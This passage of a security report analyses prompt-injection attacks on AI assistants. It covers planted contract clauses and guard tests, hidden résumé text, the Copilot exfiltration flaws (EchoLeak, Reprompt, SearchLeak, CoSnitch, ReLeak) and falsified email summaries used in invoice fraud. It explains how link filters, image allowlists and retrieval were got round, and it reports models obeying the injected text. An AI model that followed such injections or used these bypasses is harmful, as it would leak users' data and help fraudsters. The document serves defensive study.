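General language models did the same job much better. Heimann and colleagues gave two Claude models each passage and asked whether it contained text planted to manipulate an automated reader. They defined such text by whom its instructions target and what effect they have. Claude Opus 4.8 reached a paired AUC of 1.000 on both collections, which means it scored every attacked contract higher than its original. The cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.982 and 0.969. Haiku's main error was flagging the harmless request for the effective date, which it did in about 80% of contracts. Opus did not flag it.

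Running the larger model on every passage is expensive, so the researchers also tested a cascade in which Haiku reads everything and sends only the passages it flags to Opus for a final decision. This caught 90.0% of the attacks with no false positives. It cost 6.5 times less than Opus alone and only 0.02 cents more per contract than Haiku alone. Accepting only Haiku's most confident flags cost about the same as the cascade, but it caught 84.4% of the attacks and still flagged the harmless request in 65% of contracts.

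A cascade cannot recover anything that the first model misses. It is also particularly weak on claims that the point is settled. Both Claude models caught some of these, but Haiku caught more than Opus, so sending Haiku's flags to Opus loses some correct warnings. The two-part definition may be part of the reason, because such a claim isn't addressed to anyone.

The table shows no false positives for Opus, but the sample was apparently small. Haiku's rate of 5.00% on CUAD would be 25.5 of the 510 contracts, so the Claude figures can't cover the whole collection. They fit the 60 contracts that the researchers used for the attacks. Zero false positives in 60 contracts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

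The researchers wrote both the attack templates and the definition that the Claude models applied, and they tested no other company's models as guards. They did not report attacks aimed at the guard itself, such as a clause describing the next paragraph as a harmless convention. All three researchers work for Ivo, which Stanford's CodeX TechIndex lists as a provider of AI contract review. Ivo could benefit from a finding that off-the-shelf guards are inadequate and that a system built around language models works. However, the researchers have published their planted texts and prompts, and others can repeat the tests on CUAD.

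More importantly, they measured only detection, not whether a reviewing model would have answered "none" after reading each planted clause. Some of the attacks might have failed even without a guard, since the models Ye and colleagues tested rarely obeyed a plain injected command. They also did not measure delays, which could matter to a lawyer waiting for a review.

### How common the attacks are

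There are few documented cases of planted wording in real contracts. The nearest evidence comes from job applications, where applicants also want a favourable assessment and may expect software to read their documents first. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 résumés held by the recruitment software company hireEZ for hidden text meant to influence screening. Their detector flagged 2,030, or about 1%. Manual checks suggest that about 1,750 of those flags (86%) were correct.

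More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained no instruction. Their hidden text listed extra skills, made-up experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Some applicants did this in 2019, well before language models became common in recruitment, presumably to fool keyword searches. In the longer-running of the two collections, the share of résumés that were flagged stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by late 2025.

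Hidden instructions were much rarer. Based on the published percentages, they appeared in about one in 900 résumés in the more recent collection and one in 2,500 in the older one. General-purpose detectors worked poorly on these résumés. In a test with 100 manipulated résumés among 10,000, Meta's Prompt Guard found five of the manipulated ones and PromptArmor found seven. DataSentinel found 87, but it also flagged nearly all the harmless ones.

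Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the hidden text changed any hiring decision. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) counted an attack as successful only if it changed the screening result, and 16.7% of attacks still succeeded after a full set of filters. The résumés were synthetic, and some imitated an attacker who rewords the text to get around the filters.

The rate of attacks could be very different for contracts. Zhang and colleagues looked only for hidden text, so their method would miss a misleading clause in plain view. A supplier also has more to lose than a job applicant if the other side notices, but may have more money to gain. One attacked contract in 1,000 is therefore only an assumption, but it is enough to show how much of a burden false alarms would be.

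If one in 1,000 contracts contained an attack, PIGuard's false positive rate of 8.64% would produce about 86 false alarms among those 1,000. Even if PIGuard also caught the attack, only one flag in 87 would be genuine. It would probably miss an attack worded as an operative clause. When tested on the five contract-style attacks alone, PIGuard detected only one, and it flagged only 5% of the contracts containing that one.

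A legal team that handles 500 contracts a year would investigate about 43 false alarms annually and receive one attacked contract every two years. The five text patterns would raise only one or two false alarms a year, but they would catch only the crudest attacks. A language model with a 1% false positive rate would raise about five false alarms a year.

Heimann and colleagues recommend that a guard alert a lawyer instead of blocking the contract, since blocking would penalise honest suppliers whose documents are long. They also warn that lawyers who receive many false alarms will pay less attention to each one. PIGuard would have alerted the lawyer to dozens of harmless contracts before the first real attack arrived.

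## Emails that make an assistant leak company data

An email can do wider damage than a misleading contract clause, which distorts the review of one contract. If the recipient's assistant can search company files, instructions in the email can lead it to collect private data and send it to the attacker. Since January 2025, two research teams have found five flaws or groups of flaws that let outsiders steal data through Microsoft's Copilot products. Microsoft has patched them all, and neither team reports that anyone used one against a real company.

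### From the inbox to the attacker

Suppose a fraudster sends the furniture maker's purchasing manager a dull email about supplier administration that contains instructions for Copilot. The manager never opens it. A week later, the manager asks Copilot what the company pays for packaging. Copilot searches the manager's mail and files and selects both the price list and the fraudster's email, so the model receives the prices and the fraudster's instructions in the same text.

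If the model follows the instructions, it adds the prices to the end of a web address on the fraudster's server and puts that address in its answer. The server logs every address requested from it, so the fraudster only has to read the log. The manager has to click the address if it is a link, but if it belongs to an image, the manager's browser requests it automatically to display the picture. An agent that can send email could forward the price list to the fraudster instead.

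The fraudster needs every stage to work, so the company is safe if a control stops any one of them.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak is the best-documented case. Aim Labs, a research team now part of the security company Cato Networks, built the attack in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May and published it on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of software flaws. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10, while Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) also lists a score of 7.5. "Zero-click" means that the victim has to use Copilot but does not have to open the email or click anything.

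*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), by the team's leader, describes the attack in detail. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses it from public information, without reproducing it. Microsoft had a control at almost every stage of the attack.

| Stage | Control | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | A classifier that looks for injected instructions | The instructions addressed the human recipient and never mentioned AI |
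| Copilot selects the email | None that kept outside mail apart from internal files | The email covered many topics an employee might ask about |
| The model gathers private data | The user's access rights | Copilot was working for an employee who could see the data |
| The answer includes the attacker's address | A filter that removed outside links | The filter missed some ways of writing a link |
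| The browser requests the address | A list of sites from which it may load images | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch other addresses |
| The user checks the sources | References to the material Copilot used | The email contained an instruction not to mention it |

The classifier had a hard task because office mail is full of requests to compile documents. Ravia also blames a shortage of realistic training examples.

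Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a notation for formatting text that lets a writer put a link's address beside the linked words or on a separate line further down, like a footnote. The link filter failed because it removed only the first kind. The researchers then used the footnote style for an image instead of a link, so the user no longer had to click.

The browser still blocked images from unknown sites. The researchers searched its list of more than two dozen permitted entries for a service that would fetch any address on request. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system, but it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They also found one in Teams that required no action from the victim. The browser sent Teams a request with the stolen data in the address, and Teams passed it on to the attacker's server.

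Any data in Copilot's context was at risk, including the chat history and anything it had retrieved from mail, files and Teams conversations. The attacker could use the email to request the most sensitive item available, without knowing what the company held. This is another case of the confused deputy, in which text from an outsider makes the model use data the outsider has no right to see. Ravia calls it an "LLM Scope Violation".

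According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips footnote-style links and embedded images from outside content before the model reads it, but they warn that an attacker could encode the same material in another form. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. That blocks the attack earlier, but Copilot then can't use a supplier's email to answer a question about the supplier. Neither of the two accounts explains whether Microsoft changed the classifier or closed the Teams relay.

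Microsoft told Aim Labs that the flaw had affected no customers, and Reddy and Gujral also report no evidence of real attacks. Microsoft could presumably check its own server records, so its statement is some evidence that no customers were affected. Victims could have provided little evidence either way, since they would have seen at most a broken image.

Ravia presents EchoLeak as the first practical attack of its kind, but Zenity Labs, the research group of another security company, points out that researchers had known its techniques for one to two years. They had already stolen data from Bing Chat through Markdown, and Zenity's technology chief had demonstrated an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2024. EchoLeak's main advance was that it worked without the user clicking anything or directing Copilot to the malicious message.

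### Getting the email selected

A planted email has no effect until the assistant retrieves it. Many search systems use an embedding model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for passages with similar meanings. The software converts the user's question in the same way and retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest. An email that contains only commands to steal data is therefore unlikely to be retrieved for a question about packaging prices.

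Aim Labs wrote a very long email so that Copilot would retrieve it for many different questions. Search software usually splits long texts into passages, so the researchers gave each part a heading on a different office topic, such as staff onboarding or leave, and repeated the instructions under each one. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but doesn't give a success rate.

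Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured this step in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*. They point out that most earlier tests had skipped it, for example by having the user ask about the latest email and making that email the malicious one. They took 100 questions from each of 11 public document collections, which ranged from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For each question, they added one malicious text and checked whether it was among the five passages the search returned. When the text was not adapted to the question, the search never returned it among the five.

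The researchers then put a short string of words in front of the malicious text, solely to make the search select it. If *q* is the question, *x* the added string, *d* the malicious text and *E* the embedding model, the aim is to find the *x* that maximises

sim(*E*(*q*), *E*(*x* + *d*)),

where sim is cosine similarity, a standard measure of closeness that runs from −1 to 1. A program tries thousands of random strings, keeps the best and generates new ones that resemble them. It needs access to the embedding model, which anyone can buy from companies such as OpenAI, but not to the victim's files.

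In seven of the 11 collections, strings of five to ten tokens got the malicious text selected almost every time. In two harder collections, strings of about 15 tokens typically got it selected more than 80% of the time. Finding a string for one question cost as little as $0.21. The size of the collection made no noticeable difference. The attack was harder when the collection already held several documents that closely matched the question, because the malicious text had to outrank them.

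The researchers also tested complete attacks on a mailbox from the public archive of the collapsed energy company Enron. They used another AI model to write ten questions the mailbox's owner might ask, then planted one malicious email for each question. The assistants ran on GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4o mini and could search mail, send messages and run programs. The table gives the success rates for emails that contained both the optimised string and the user's question.

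| Effect of the planted email | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| One agent sends a phishing link to all the user's contacts | 98% | 84% |
| One agent runs a program that steals the user's access keys | 2% | 22% |
| A team of agents runs such a program | 80% | 36% |

The search selected the email in nearly every trial, so the low figures reflect what the model did after reading it. Chang and colleagues suggest that teams of agents were more vulnerable with GPT-4o because the agent that runs programs never sees the malicious email and treats the code it receives from another agent as legitimate. Both models are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

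The results also suggest that an attacker often doesn't need the optimised string. When the researchers copied the user's question into the email, the search selected that email every time in four of the five kinds of attack they tested. In the fifth, it did so 56% of the time with GPT-4o and 63% with GPT-4o mini. An attacker who can guess the question may therefore find it easy to get a malicious email retrieved from a single employee's mailbox.

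A stranger's main difficulty would be guessing the question, and the researchers gave their attacker the exact wording. But the guess may not need to be perfect. In most of the document collections, rewording the question reduced the optimised attack's success by less than ten percentage points. A fraudster who has taken over a supplier's mailbox would also know which prices, orders and renewals the purchasing manager is likely to ask about.

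The attacker may also have to guess the embedding model. Strings built for one small Qwen model worked 10% of the time against OpenAI's model, while strings built for OpenAI's model worked 74% of the time on average across the models tested. Ravia's team did not know which embedding model Copilot used. Chang and colleagues tested only embedding search. Some products add keyword matching or a second round of ranking, and either might stop the attack.

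Some requests bypass the barrier. If the manager asks for a summary of today's unread mail, the assistant selects messages by date, so it will include the fraudster's email whatever its topic.

### Later attacks on Copilot

The data security company Varonis found three further flaws that attackers could exploit with a link instead of relying on retrieval. A web address can include text for Copilot's request box, and Copilot treated that text as though the user had typed it, giving the attacker's words the user's authority. The link led to a genuine Microsoft site, so filters that look for suspicious addresses were unlikely to block it.

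Varonis' *Reprompt* describes a link-based attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version. Copilot removed private data from the web addresses it fetched, but only on the first request, so the researchers bypassed this safeguard by telling it to do everything twice. After each reply, their server sent a new instruction, so nobody could tell from the original link what the attacker would take. The theft continued even if the user closed the chat.

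The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that Varonis told Microsoft about Reprompt in August 2025 and that the patch came in January 2026. *Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Attack Enables Stealthy Data Exfiltration* (Underhill, 2026) covered the disclosure on 14 January. Business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot were not at risk.

*SearchLeak* (Varonis, June 2026) describes an attack in which one click made Copilot search the victim's mail and put what it found, such as a security code in a subject line, into an image address. Microsoft's software disabled images in Copilot's answers only after the answer was complete, so the browser had already requested the image while the text was still appearing. The request went to Bing's image search, which was on the list of permitted sites, and Bing fetched the attacker's address.

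According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026), Microsoft scored SearchLeak's severity at 6.5 because the victim has to click, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, assuming the victim didn't have to do anything. That assumption conflicts with Varonis's description.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) covers another attack on the consumer version. The researchers repeatedly asked Copilot why a link could not run a request automatically, and one of its explanations included an undocumented setting that allowed a link to do so. Copilot could then read any Gmail, Google Drive, calendar or OneDrive account the user had connected. In one test it retrieved an email containing a password. The attack sent data out through Copilot's ordinary function for summarising web pages, so it did not need an image. United Nations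 University gives the severity as 8.8, higher than either score for SearchLeak, even though SearchLeak affected the business product.

CoSnitch also included a way to plant lasting instructions. If the user asked Copilot to summarise a malicious web page, hidden text on the page could add an entry to Copilot's memory. The entry stayed active in later chats, even after a password change, until the user deleted it. An attacker could use it to steal data and distort later answers.

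*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes three more zero-click attacks, published in December 2026 by the EchoLeak team at Cato AI Labs. As in EchoLeak, the malicious email could sit unread until the user asked Copilot for something else. *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that the data left through an image address, a link to a saved file or program code. The attacks were security research, and Cato knows of no affected customers, although the headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) refers to hackers and a "campaign".

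| Attack | Product | Clicks | Data at risk | Way out | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | 0 | Chat history and retrieved mail, files and Teams conversations | Image request through Teams | May 2025 |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | 1 | Personal details, past conversations, files the user had opened | Copilot's web requests | January 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | 1 | Mail, calendar, SharePoint and OneDrive | Image request through Bing | By June 2026 |
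| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | 1 | Connected mail, files and calendars; past chats | Copilot's web requests | August 2026 |
| ReLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | 0 | Work mail, chats and files | Image address, saved file link or code | September and November 2026 |

Other companies' assistants have had related weaknesses. Varonis credits the security company Tenable with earlier research on prompts carried in ChatGPT links, and LayerX Security with similar work on the search assistant Perplexity. Varonis also found a one-click leak in software company Atlassian's assistant, which can connect to Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. By June 2025, Willison had seen attacks of the same general type as EchoLeak in a dozen products.

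CoSnitch shows that mail can also leak through an assistant from a company other than the mail provider. Copilot could read the stolen Gmail messages because the user had given it permission, and Varonis found no flaw in Gmail itself. A company that uses Gmail therefore also has to consider which other assistants its employees have connected.

Two teams found all five Copilot cases, and both had chosen to study Copilot repeatedly, so the cases don't show that Microsoft's assistant is less secure than Google's or OpenAI's.

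### What the patches fixed

Microsoft seems to have closed individual routes through the image channel but left the channel itself open. Ravia's 2025 article listed every site from which Copilot's page could load images, including Teams and Bing. EchoLeak used Teams, and SearchLeak used Bing a year later. One of the ReLeak attacks also sent an image request through Bing, according to Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026), and Microsoft finished patching the ReLeak attacks five months after Varonis published SearchLeak. It is unclear whether SearchLeak and the ReLeak attack used the same Bing function.

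Several other controls failed because they covered only part of what they were supposed to protect. EchoLeak used a style of link that the link filter missed, Reprompt got past a safeguard that checked only the first request, and SearchLeak got past one that took effect after the browser had acted. A patch for the missing case stops the published attack, but other researchers or criminals can still look for other gaps.

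To remove the image channel entirely, Microsoft would have to ensure that Copilot's answers never cause the browser to request an address an outsider can influence. It could stop showing web images in answers, or load only those that its own server had approved one by one. Users would lose some pictures and previews. None of the accounts of EchoLeak or SearchLeak describes such a change.

Reddy and Gujral expect that strict image rules, or a server that fetches only approved images, would stop a zero-click leak like EchoLeak, but they do not expect labels on outside text to be enough on their own. Their assessment is theoretical, and EchoLeak itself got past a list of permitted sites, so the protection depends heavily on how the rules are written.

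SharePoint has an example of a more complete fix. Microsoft had already stopped developers from running their own server code on SharePoint Online pages, so Ravia's team could not use such code to pass on stolen data, however it worded the email. But the team found another SharePoint function that would fetch an outside address, and then the one in Teams that made the attack easier.

Even a complete ban on images would not have stopped the ReLeak attacks that used saved files or program code. AIAIAI.FYI reports that Microsoft's documentation described a block on outgoing traffic from the sandbox, the isolated environment where Copilot runs code, but the block failed. Each new function that can contact another computer gives an attacker another possible way to get data out, and Microsoft has been adding such functions quickly.

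Customers also depend on how quickly Microsoft fixes flaws. It took about four months to fix EchoLeak, five for Reprompt and eight for CoSnitch. Ravia believes no administrator setting could have prevented EchoLeak. But Microsoft can patch a cloud service for everyone at once, so customers did not have to install anything.

*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Cato researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells AI security products and benefits from that conclusion, but three new zero-click attacks on Copilot, which EchoLeak also targeted, are good evidence for it.

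Varonis recommends reviewing every permitted site that fetches addresses supplied by users. If Microsoft had done this thoroughly after EchoLeak, it would probably have found the Bing function before Varonis did.

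## Emails that falsify summaries and support payment fraud

An assistant can help a fraudster get paid without sending data out of the company, if its summary makes a false invoice look genuine or urgent, or omits the detail that would have made the reader suspicious. An agent can also forward the invoice to the people who pay it. Researchers have falsified summaries in tests, and in October 2026 two security companies described emails in which real attackers had tried to steer an assistant. There seems to be no confirmed case of a company losing money this way, and most of the hidden text that security companies report finding in email seems to target spam filters.

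### How a summary can help a fraudster

Invoice fraud is common even without AI. The Association for Financial Professionals found that 76% of US organisations experienced attempted or actual payments fraud in 2025, according to Eftsure's *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money*. That figure includes failed attempts, so it doesn't measure how many organisations lost money.

Suppose a fraudster poses as the furniture maker's packaging supplier and emails the financial controller an invoice with new bank details. A controller who opens the email might notice that the sender's address is slightly wrong. An assistant might summarise it as "Packaging supplier sent an invoice with new bank details, due Friday", which matches the text of the email but omits the address, the best clue to the fraud. Text planted in the email could also lead the assistant to add false information to the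 summary, for example that a colleague has already confirmed the new details.

### A summary replaced by hidden text

Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes the best-documented test of this kind, an August 2026 experiment at the security company Forcepoint. Gibney built an Outlook add-in that joined each email's headers and body into a single text and sent it to Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In the system prompt, Gibney told the model only that it was an email summariser and should summarise the email.

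Gibney then compared two versions of an email about an invoice. They looked almost identical in Outlook, but one contained hidden text that described the visible message as a superseded draft, supplied different details and instructed the model not to mention any of this. The reader saw 537 characters, while the model received 1,009, including the 472-character injection.

| Detail in the summary | Ordinary email | Email with hidden text |
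|---|---|---|
| False amount of €46,200, more than five times the real one | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| False date and time, 3 September at 14:00 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Real deadline of 21 August | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Person named in the visible email | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

None of the ten false summaries mixed the two versions or mentioned the hidden text, so a reader had no reason to open the original. The original showed the real amount, and the only visible trace of the injection was extra white space above the sign-off. Outlook's editor removed most hidden formatting when Gibney pasted it in. But when a program sent the email, Outlook did not remove the hidden formatting on arrival.

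Gibney fixed the four criteria before running the test, which rules out choosing the most dramatic results afterwards. However, the score of ten out of ten is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gibney set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choices, to zero. This made the ten runs closer to one repeated trial than to ten separate trials. The test also covered only one message and one model, in a system that Gibney deliberately built without safeguards.

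Gibney states these limits in the article. But ReversingLabs, which also sells security products, reports Gibney as saying that the attack succeeds reliably in production conditions. The test used a laboratory add-in with no safeguards, so it can't show that.

The result also contrasts with Ye and colleagues' test, in which nearly all the models rarely followed a plain injected command. Their command was to upload a secret file, whereas Gibney's was to write a summary with different figures. The second request may be harder for models to recognize as malicious, since people do send corrections to earlier drafts. Differences in the models and system prompts could also explain the gap.

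### A forged thread in plain view

Ahmed (2026), in *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text*, reports that for Gibney's next test, the Forcepoint team made six emails containing forged thread content. The team put this content in plain view, put it below 30 blank lines, or hid it. The forged content could change the summary even when it was visible and contained nothing that resembled a command.

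An email reply usually includes a copy of the earlier messages, and the sender can edit that copy. A fraudster could add an exchange in which the purchasing manager appears to approve the supplier's new bank details. The manager would know that the exchange never happened, but a model that receives only this email cannot verify this. Software could search the manager's mailbox for the quoted messages.

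Such a thread resembles the contract clause claiming that lawyers for both sides have already settled a point. It contains no hidden text or commands, so it passes both a comparison of the extracted text with the visible email and a guard that looks for commands. Six emails are too few to show how often the method would succeed.

Fraudsters already forge email threads to deceive people. *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) describes a campaign of more than a million emails that Microsoft found in early August. The senders posed as company executives forwarding an invoice from ServiceNow, a business software company, and told accounts payable departments to pay nearly $50,000. Each email included a forged exchange between the executive and ServiceNow. About 88% of the targets were American. Sublime Security, which sells email security software, found a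 similar fraud with a fully invented thread that began with a message supposedly from a ServiceNow executive.

Some recipients of these emails probably use AI summaries. If so, their assistants have already processed forged threads that fraudsters wrote for people. An assistant could repeat the false history even if nobody planned to attack the assistant, and nobody would count the case as prompt injection.

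### False alerts in Gemini and Copilot

Other researchers have falsified summaries in commercial products. In a demonstration covered by IT Brew (2025), a hidden command in an email made Google's Gemini add a false security alert to its summary. The researcher had submitted the demonstration to 0din, a programme that pays people for finding flaws in AI systems. In 2026 the security company Permiso produced a similar alert in Microsoft's Copilot that looked like an official Microsoft message.

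A false alert may be more convincing in an assistant's summary than in an email, because it appears in the part of the screen where the user expects messages from Microsoft or Google. Employees who have learned to distrust strange emails may still trust their own assistant.

eSecurity Planet's *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* reports that researchers who tested this kind of attack stressed that their findings did not indicate widespread use by criminals. KnowBe4's *Are Your AI Assistants the Next Attack Surface?* warns that injected instructions can get past an assistant's guardrails and compromise the data in an inbox. KnowBe4 sells email security and staff training, and its warning concerns data more than false summaries.

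A false alert can lead to payment fraud if it persuades an employee to give away a password. The attacker can then sign in and use the employee's assistant. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) describes this stage in a simulated attack. The testers, who already controlled an employee's mailbox, asked Copilot about the company's structure and the employee's current conversations. They found a thread with the chief executive and had Copilot draft the next message in the employee's style.

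A fraudster who is signed in to someone else's account can use Copilot without prompt injection, because Copilot treats whoever is signed in as its user. The fraudster can ask it to find a conversation in which a request for money would seem normal, instead of reading through months of correspondence.

### The $88,000 invoices

*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that Sublime observed on 22 October 2026, in which attackers combined invoice fraud with an instruction for an AI agent. The emails went mainly to financial controllers and carried invoices for about $88,000 that appeared to come from a North American cybersecurity company. The senders posed as chief executives or co-founders of the target companies, included forged reply chains, and offered a 10% discount that would soon expire.

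All of that was ordinary fraud aimed at the controller. The emails also contained an instruction hidden from the controller with both invisible formatting and invisible characters. An agent that read the mailbox and followed the instruction would forward the message, with its PDF invoice unchanged, to an address that looked like an accounts payable mailbox at the same company.

The attacker did not ask the agent to pay anything or reveal any data. But if the agent had forwarded the email, the accounts department would have received the invoice from its own financial controller, and a clerk might reasonably have taken this as approval. The attacker would have used the controller's authority through the agent, as in Hardy's story of the compiler. Controls on outgoing data would have had no effect because the message would have stayed inside the company.

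Many mail systems let a sender add a tag to an address after a plus sign and still deliver the message to the mailbox named before it. The attacker used a version of the controller's username as the tag in this address, which suggests research on each target. The attacker may have guessed the mailbox name, though, and the forwarded invoice would presumably have bounced at any company without a mailbox of that name.

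Sublime gave the email to several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summary, and some recognised the injection and recommended reporting the email. None of these responses would have helped the attacker much, and a summary that included the hidden text might have alerted the controller. However, these results don't show what an agent would have done, because a model that leaves an instruction out of its summary may still follow it when it has a tool for forwarding mail.

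Using invisible characters may have made the attack less effective. In Graves's tests, models without tools or hints almost never followed instructions written this way. However, some of the models Sublime tested could evidently read the characters, so newer models may follow such instructions more often. The attacker could have hidden ordinary letters instead, as Gibney did, but mail filters could have read those more easily.

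Trent does not say how many emails Sublime saw or whether anyone paid. Sublime promoted its own defence against email prompt injection on 21 October, observed the campaign the next day, and published its account on 26 October. It therefore had a commercial reason to publicise the case, and it may have found the campaign because it had begun looking harder for such attacks.

### A phishing email with a message for the assistant

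Barracuda, another email security company, had published its own example on 7 October. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the message looked like an ordinary internal email. Its sender and recipient addresses were the same, and it came from a public-sector domain and had a trusted spam score. It carried a password-protected attachment, which security software may be unable to inspect, and gave the password in the text. Opening the attachment would have led to stolen passwords or malware.

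The email also contained a hidden instruction that could make the assistant's summary present the message as legitimate or urgent. This might prompt a recipient who had overlooked or ignored the email to open it. The method suits assistants that rank messages by priority, as Copilot does.

Barracuda's real-world examples also include an invoice email with a hidden instruction to add a false priority task to the summary. The task was to change a supplier's payment details. This closely resembles the furniture maker's case, but Mascellino gives no date, target or outcome for the Barracuda email.

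Barracuda did not say how widespread the phishing campaign was. Mascellino also does not say whether the hidden instruction changed any assistant's summary. Because the email had a good spam score, at least some copies probably reached an inbox.

### Hidden text aimed at filters

Real attackers have tried to influence office assistants, but the evidence suggests that they rarely do so. In *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in June that "almost all" of the prompt injections Sublime was seeing were attempts to make AI security tools pass a malicious email as harmless. Their colleagues Bertiger and Wescott had written in May that attacks on agents that manage mailboxes were mostly demonstrations, and that they expected few real ones until such agents became normal.

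Sublime defines prompt injection broadly enough to include text that doesn't tell a model to do anything. In one of Bertiger and Wescott's examples, a fake cloud storage notice contained hidden text from a genuine Adidas newsletter. In another, a fake health insurance email contained a passage from a romance novel. The attackers apparently hoped that enough harmless text would make the whole email look harmless to a filter. Bertiger and Wescott put the kind of prompt injection that makes headlines at less than 1%, presumably of all the cases they count.

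Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* also uses "direct" and "indirect" injection in an unusual way. It calls an email that tries to control an agent "direct" injection and one that tries to fool a security filter "indirect", although both are indirect under the usual definition. A reader who compares Sublime's statements with other companies' figures could easily count the wrong attacks.

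Hidden text is an old way to get past filters. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, monitored its use from March 2024 to July 2025 and found that attackers were increasingly adding irrelevant hidden content to emails, partly to confuse software that identifies an email's language. It is unclear how well the newer versions work against AI filters. Wescott told IT Brew, "We did not see it work", but had seen a few dozen unique cases in the week of the interview. Each case is a different version of the trick, which an attacker can send to thousands of people.

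Some attackers include instructions for AI filters in their emails. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 whose hidden text told a language model to classify it as benign. StrongestLayer, the security company that reported the email, found that the hidden text also contained irrelevant comments in several languages.

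An attacker's purpose is not always clear from the text. The phishing email that Scholten and Filar examined contained small print that imitated web browser data and an AI assistant's description of its own rules. They read this as an attempt to confuse an AI scanner, but it could also be left over from an AI tool the attacker used. TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* covers a similar case, in which the researcher who found the hidden prompts could not rule out that they were meaningless filler or a deliberate false trail.

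### Microsoft's search for hidden instructions

Microsoft has the largest published body of data, though it covers only one way of hiding text. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes a search of customers' email for invisible characters that attackers can use to write instructions for a model. Excluding flag emojis, most matches were harmless and came from security software, mailbox providers and researchers testing the technique.

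On 8 February 2026, the search matched about 21,000 emails. The next day it matched more than 1.3 million, and the daily number later peaked at 2.37 million. The high volume lasted until mid-May, with almost no matches at weekends. About 96% of the matching emails followed one phishing pattern, in which senders with names suggesting loans and business finance offered credit to companies.

The researchers read a sample of these emails and found no instructions for an AI assistant. The senders had used the invisible characters only to split words such as "funding". Microsoft's checks that don't rely on these characters, such as checks of the sender's reputation, flagged more than 99% of the emails.

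The search therefore found a technique from AI security research in millions of emails, but no evidence that anyone was using it against assistants. Such emails may still have existed. The researchers read only a sample, and the remaining 4% of a million emails is 40,000, enough to include a small campaign against selected companies. Sublime's invoice emails, which used the same characters, appeared five months after the high-volume phishing ended. The search would also have missed instructions written in ordinary characters and hidden by formatting, as in Gibney's test, and forged threads in visible text.

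This finding gives Microsoft, which also sells email security, less to advertise than a wave of attacks on assistants would have. The same is true of Sublime's statements in May and June. Companies that sell protection against prompt injection have little reason to understate how common it is, so their reports that real attacks on assistants are rare deserve more weight than their warnings.

Even millions of matches are a small part of all phishing. Paubox cites a Microsoft count of 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first quarter of 2026, or about 92 million a day. Matches from the search for invisible characters equaled about 2.6% of that daily average on the search's busiest day.

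Attacks on assistants may be becoming more common. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools to use against AI agents. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs an AI security project at the software security non-profit OWASP, told ReversingLabs that people were discussing and selling such tools in underground communities. But Wilson had seen no evidence that prompt injection had become a routine, large-scale method of email attack.

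### Attempts, deliveries and losses

An attack through a summary costs a company money only if the email arrives, the assistant processes the planted text and is influenced by it, and an employee or agent acts on the result. Most published cases provide evidence only for the first one or two of these stages.

| Case | Did a real attacker send it? | Did it get through? | Did an AI system follow it? | Reported loss |
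|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forcepoint's hidden-text test | No | Yes, to a test mailbox | Yes, in 10 of 10 runs | None, as a test |
| Sublime's $88,000 invoices | Yes | Unknown | No reported case | None |
| Barracuda's phishing email | Yes | Probably | Unknown | None |
| Hidden newsletter and novel text | Yes | Sublime caught its two examples | Wescott saw no success | None |
| "Funding" emails found by Microsoft | Yes, but the sample contained no instructions | Microsoft's other checks flagged over 99% | Does not apply | Unknown |

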